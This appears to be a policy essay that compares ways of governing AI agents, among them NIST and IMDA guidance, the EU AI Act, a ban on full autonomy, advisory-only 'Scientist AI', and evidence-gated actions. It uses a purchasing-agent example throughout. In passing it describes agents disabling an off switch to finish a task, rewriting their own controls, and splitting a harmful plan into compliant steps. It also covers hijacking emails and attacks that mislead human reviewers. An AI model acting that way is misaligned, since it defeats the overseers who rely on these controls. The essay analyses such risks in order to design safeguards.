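| US standards work on agents | Voluntary, and partly still in preparation | Identity, authorisation and tests for hijacking | Attacks, and the mistrust that slows adoption |
| Principles from an expert meeting in Singapore, May 2026 | None | Ten practices, from limited permissions to human oversight | Compromised, misused or malfunctioning agents |

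Guidance from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) treats agents mainly as a security problem, as does the American standards work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, has warned that defences that resist known hijacking attempts may fail against new ones, so tests have to keep changing.

IMDA's framework is more detailed about human oversight. It recommends that companies require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and wherever the user has set a limit. A case study applying it to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, recommends running the off switch on a separate system that the agent can't reach. This is good advice because an agent with wide access to a computer might otherwise disable the switch by accident or to finish its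 task.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its strictest duties depend mainly on what a system is for, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, whereas one that buys bearings probably wouldn't. For high-risk systems, people must be able to override or reverse the output and to stop the system with a button or something similar. People affected by certain decisions also have a right to an explanation. The Act therefore covers the hiring agent fairly well, but it gives much less protection to a supplier that goes out of business because a thousand purchasing agents stopped buying from it on the same day.

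These texts deal extensively with error and attack. They also ask for human oversight, but usually because a person may catch a mistake, not to preserve human influence. That reason no longer holds if software becomes better at catching mistakes. Anthropic's automatic checker already stopped a far greater number of dangerous commands than human testers did, so if the only aim were to prevent errors, the checker would be the better choice. A rule meant to preserve human influence would keep a person involved even if software caught more mistakes.

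The experts who met in Singapore came closest to addressing gradual disempowerment. In one short paragraph, their research agenda cites the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, and recommends studying it and discussing how people can keep meaningful control of institutions. But none of the ten practices for companies deals with gradual disempowerment. The experts acknowledged that an agent could satisfy all ten and still contribute to harm that spreads through society to people who never used it.

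Leaving the gradual loss of human influence to researchers may be reasonable for now. Cybersecurity agencies have no mandate to decide how much of the economy people should run, a standards body can test a product more easily than a trend, and the evidence that people are losing influence is weak. But the official texts mostly address a different question and don't assess that evidence, so a company that follows all of them has no assurance about the loss of influence.

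### Banning full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues draw the simpler conclusion that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They sort systems into five levels by how much a model controls the way a program runs. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At the next three levels, the model chooses between fixed paths, then decides how to use a tool, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, the only one they would ban, the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people have set.

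Mitchell and colleagues support their case by comparing the benefits and risks at each level of autonomy for values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They find that the risks to people grow as users give up control. Some benefits grow too, since a more autonomous system needs less help, but they think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance. They reached this view by reviewing research and product descriptions and didn't measure harm at each level.

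The ban does not cover the purchasing agent, which is on the second-highest level because it decides which tools to use and when. That agent can still send $50,000 to a thief. A coding agent that writes programs inside a sealed test environment may look more autonomous but can do much less damage. The levels describe who controls the software, which is only loosely related to what the software can affect.

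The ban would also do little about gradual disempowerment, since a society could hand over most of its decisions to semi-autonomous agents. The ban's best feature is that it sets a limit before anyone has to prove that a particular system is dangerous. If an agent could rewrite its own controls, waiting for evidence of harm might leave people with no reliable way to respond. The case for a ban is strong for such systems, but it weakens as the limits around the code get firmer.

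### AI that advises without acting

Another proposal is to keep much of AI's usefulness while avoiding agents. In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and several colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". It would form theories about the world and answer questions, with a measure of its own uncertainty, but wouldn't have goals or act on its answers. It could also estimate the probability that an action proposed by an AI agent would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

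For the manufacturer, this would mean a system that compares the quotes, explains which is best and leaves the order to a buyer. A trick in a supplier's email might still distort the recommendation, but it couldn't cause a payment by itself.

Scaffolding can still turn an adviser into an agent, because somebody only has to feed its answers into software that carries them out, and companies have a commercial reason to do this. A rule would therefore have to restrict what people connect to the system as well as how developers train it. An adviser may also gain great influence without acting, if the buyer comes to accept every recommendation. The proposal is more promising as a way of checking agents than as a replacement for them. The experts in Singapore listed such guardrails as a subject for research, which suggests that they don't yet regard them as ready.

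### Rules for actions

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) starts from the way societies already control powerful people. When a doctor prescribes a controlled drug, the prescription requires a valid licence, a patient record and a check for dangerous interactions. Different authorities vouch for each of these, and nobody has to monitor the doctor's thoughts.

For the manufacturer, the idea would work roughly like this. The purchasing agent can plan however it likes but has no power to pay a new supplier. To make such a payment, it sends a request to a separate system, which gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence required. The agent then collects signed statements from the bank that the account belongs to the supplier, from the business register that the supplier exists, and from the warehouse that the goods have arrived. Each statement carries the request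 number and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for a different payment. If any statement is missing, the system blocks the payment.

The fraudster's email would fail here, even if it deceived the model, because the fraudster can't produce the bank's signature. The scheme also has a considerable advantage over rules that depend on a degree of autonomy. It avoids the dispute over what counts as an agent, since the same conditions could apply to a person, a simple script or an AI system.

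Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits. Somebody has to decide which actions are risky enough to include. A signature shows that someone used the warehouse's key to sign a statement, but the warehouse may be mistaken or a thief may have stolen the key. Collecting evidence takes time, which is acceptable for a large payment but wasteful for an order for a box of screws. An agent could also divide a harmful plan into steps that each meet the conditions. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working demonstration but doesn't report how it performs in a real organisation.

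Gradual disempowerment could continue unchecked under this scheme. If software at the bank, the register and the warehouse issued the statements automatically, every payment could meet strict conditions without any person knowing about it. The company could add a buyer's signature to the list, but this would help only to the extent that the buyer examined the payment before signing.

### Existing law and resilience

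The last alternative is to have no special rules for agents. Contract law already determines who bears the cost of a bad order, fraud is a crime whatever tools the fraudster uses, and negligence law can apply to a company that deploys software carelessly. General laws are also useful because courts can apply them to products nobody had imagined when the laws were written. A detailed rule from early 2025 might have regulated a kind of agent that hardly anyone uses today.

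People who favour this approach can also put more effort into resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Banks could delay unusual payments so that customers can cancel them, and hospitals could keep backups that an agent can't delete. These measures also help against human mistakes and ordinary thieves, so they are worthwhile even if the forecasts about AI are wrong. The experts in Singapore made resilience one of the four main parts of their research agenda because AI incidents were increasing. It previously had no part of its own.

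Existing law works best when a victim knows about the harm, can prove who caused it and can find someone who can pay. Agents make each of these harder. A supplier may never learn that an agent leaked its prices, and can't prove the leak without a log. Chan and colleagues add that one agent might give both financial and legal advice, which different authorities regulate. A modest rule that required companies to keep records and name a responsible person would therefore support existing law.

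Resilience works for losses that people can notice and reverse, such as a mistaken payment. But it can't undo the release of a secret, and it offers little protection against a slow change in which each step is legal and causes no visible failure.

### Where the remedies conflict

Measures that work well separately can conflict, and monitoring is the clearest case. A provider that connects its customers' records to catch criminals can also see what thousands of manufacturers pay for their parts and which suppliers are in trouble. Chan and colleagues identify privacy and the concentration of power as problems for their own proposals and call for further study before anyone adopts them. A central register of agents raises the same concern about the state, particularly where the government already watches its critics.

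Each company could instead keep its own logs and open them only after an incident. That would spread this power more widely, but nobody would see a pattern across companies until it had done some damage. An independent body could also hold the logs. It would need good security, because logs containing passwords, prices and private messages are a valuable target for thieves.

Liability can also discourage logging. A careful record of everything the purchasing agent did is useful evidence for a supplier that wants to sue. If the law punishes documented mistakes but doesn't penalize poor records, the manufacturer has a reason to record as little as possible. The law could presume that a company was at fault when it can't produce a log, but that would be hard on a small company that lost its records innocently.

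Making agents more loyal has mixed effects too. A perfectly loyal agent wouldn't favour its developer's marketplace, which protects the manufacturer. But an agent perfectly loyal to a fraudster would help with the fraud, and one that considers only its own company's interests will ignore how its purchases affect anyone else. Kolt therefore argues that agents should serve more interests than those of their users, but leaves open who chooses those interests. If a few developers do, they gain influence over decisions in every company that uses their products.

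Human approval can become a formality when reviewers get too many requests. Making reviewers legally responsible doesn't give them more time, and may only give the company someone to blame. Researchers at Google DeepMind also expect attackers to target reviewers, by wearing them down with requests or by making an agent present a harmless-looking summary. Requiring approval only for important actions would probably do more good than requiring it for everything, though it would leave many small decisions entirely to the agent.

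The three arguments conflict directly when agents supervise other agents. Suppose the manufacturer's agents make five harmful errors a day and a supervising agent catches nine out of ten. One error then gets through every two days. A manager who checks a random tenth of the remaining actions will find an error about once every 20 working days, and so will get very little practice at recognising one. The supervising agent therefore protects the company from mistakes but leaves the manager less able to judge how well it works.

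As a compromise, supervising agents could block any action, but only a person could give final approval to the largest ones. This would slow the manufacturer down, and its rivals too if the rule covered them. The manufacturer would also have to make sure that whoever approved the largest orders still knew roughly what bearings should cost.
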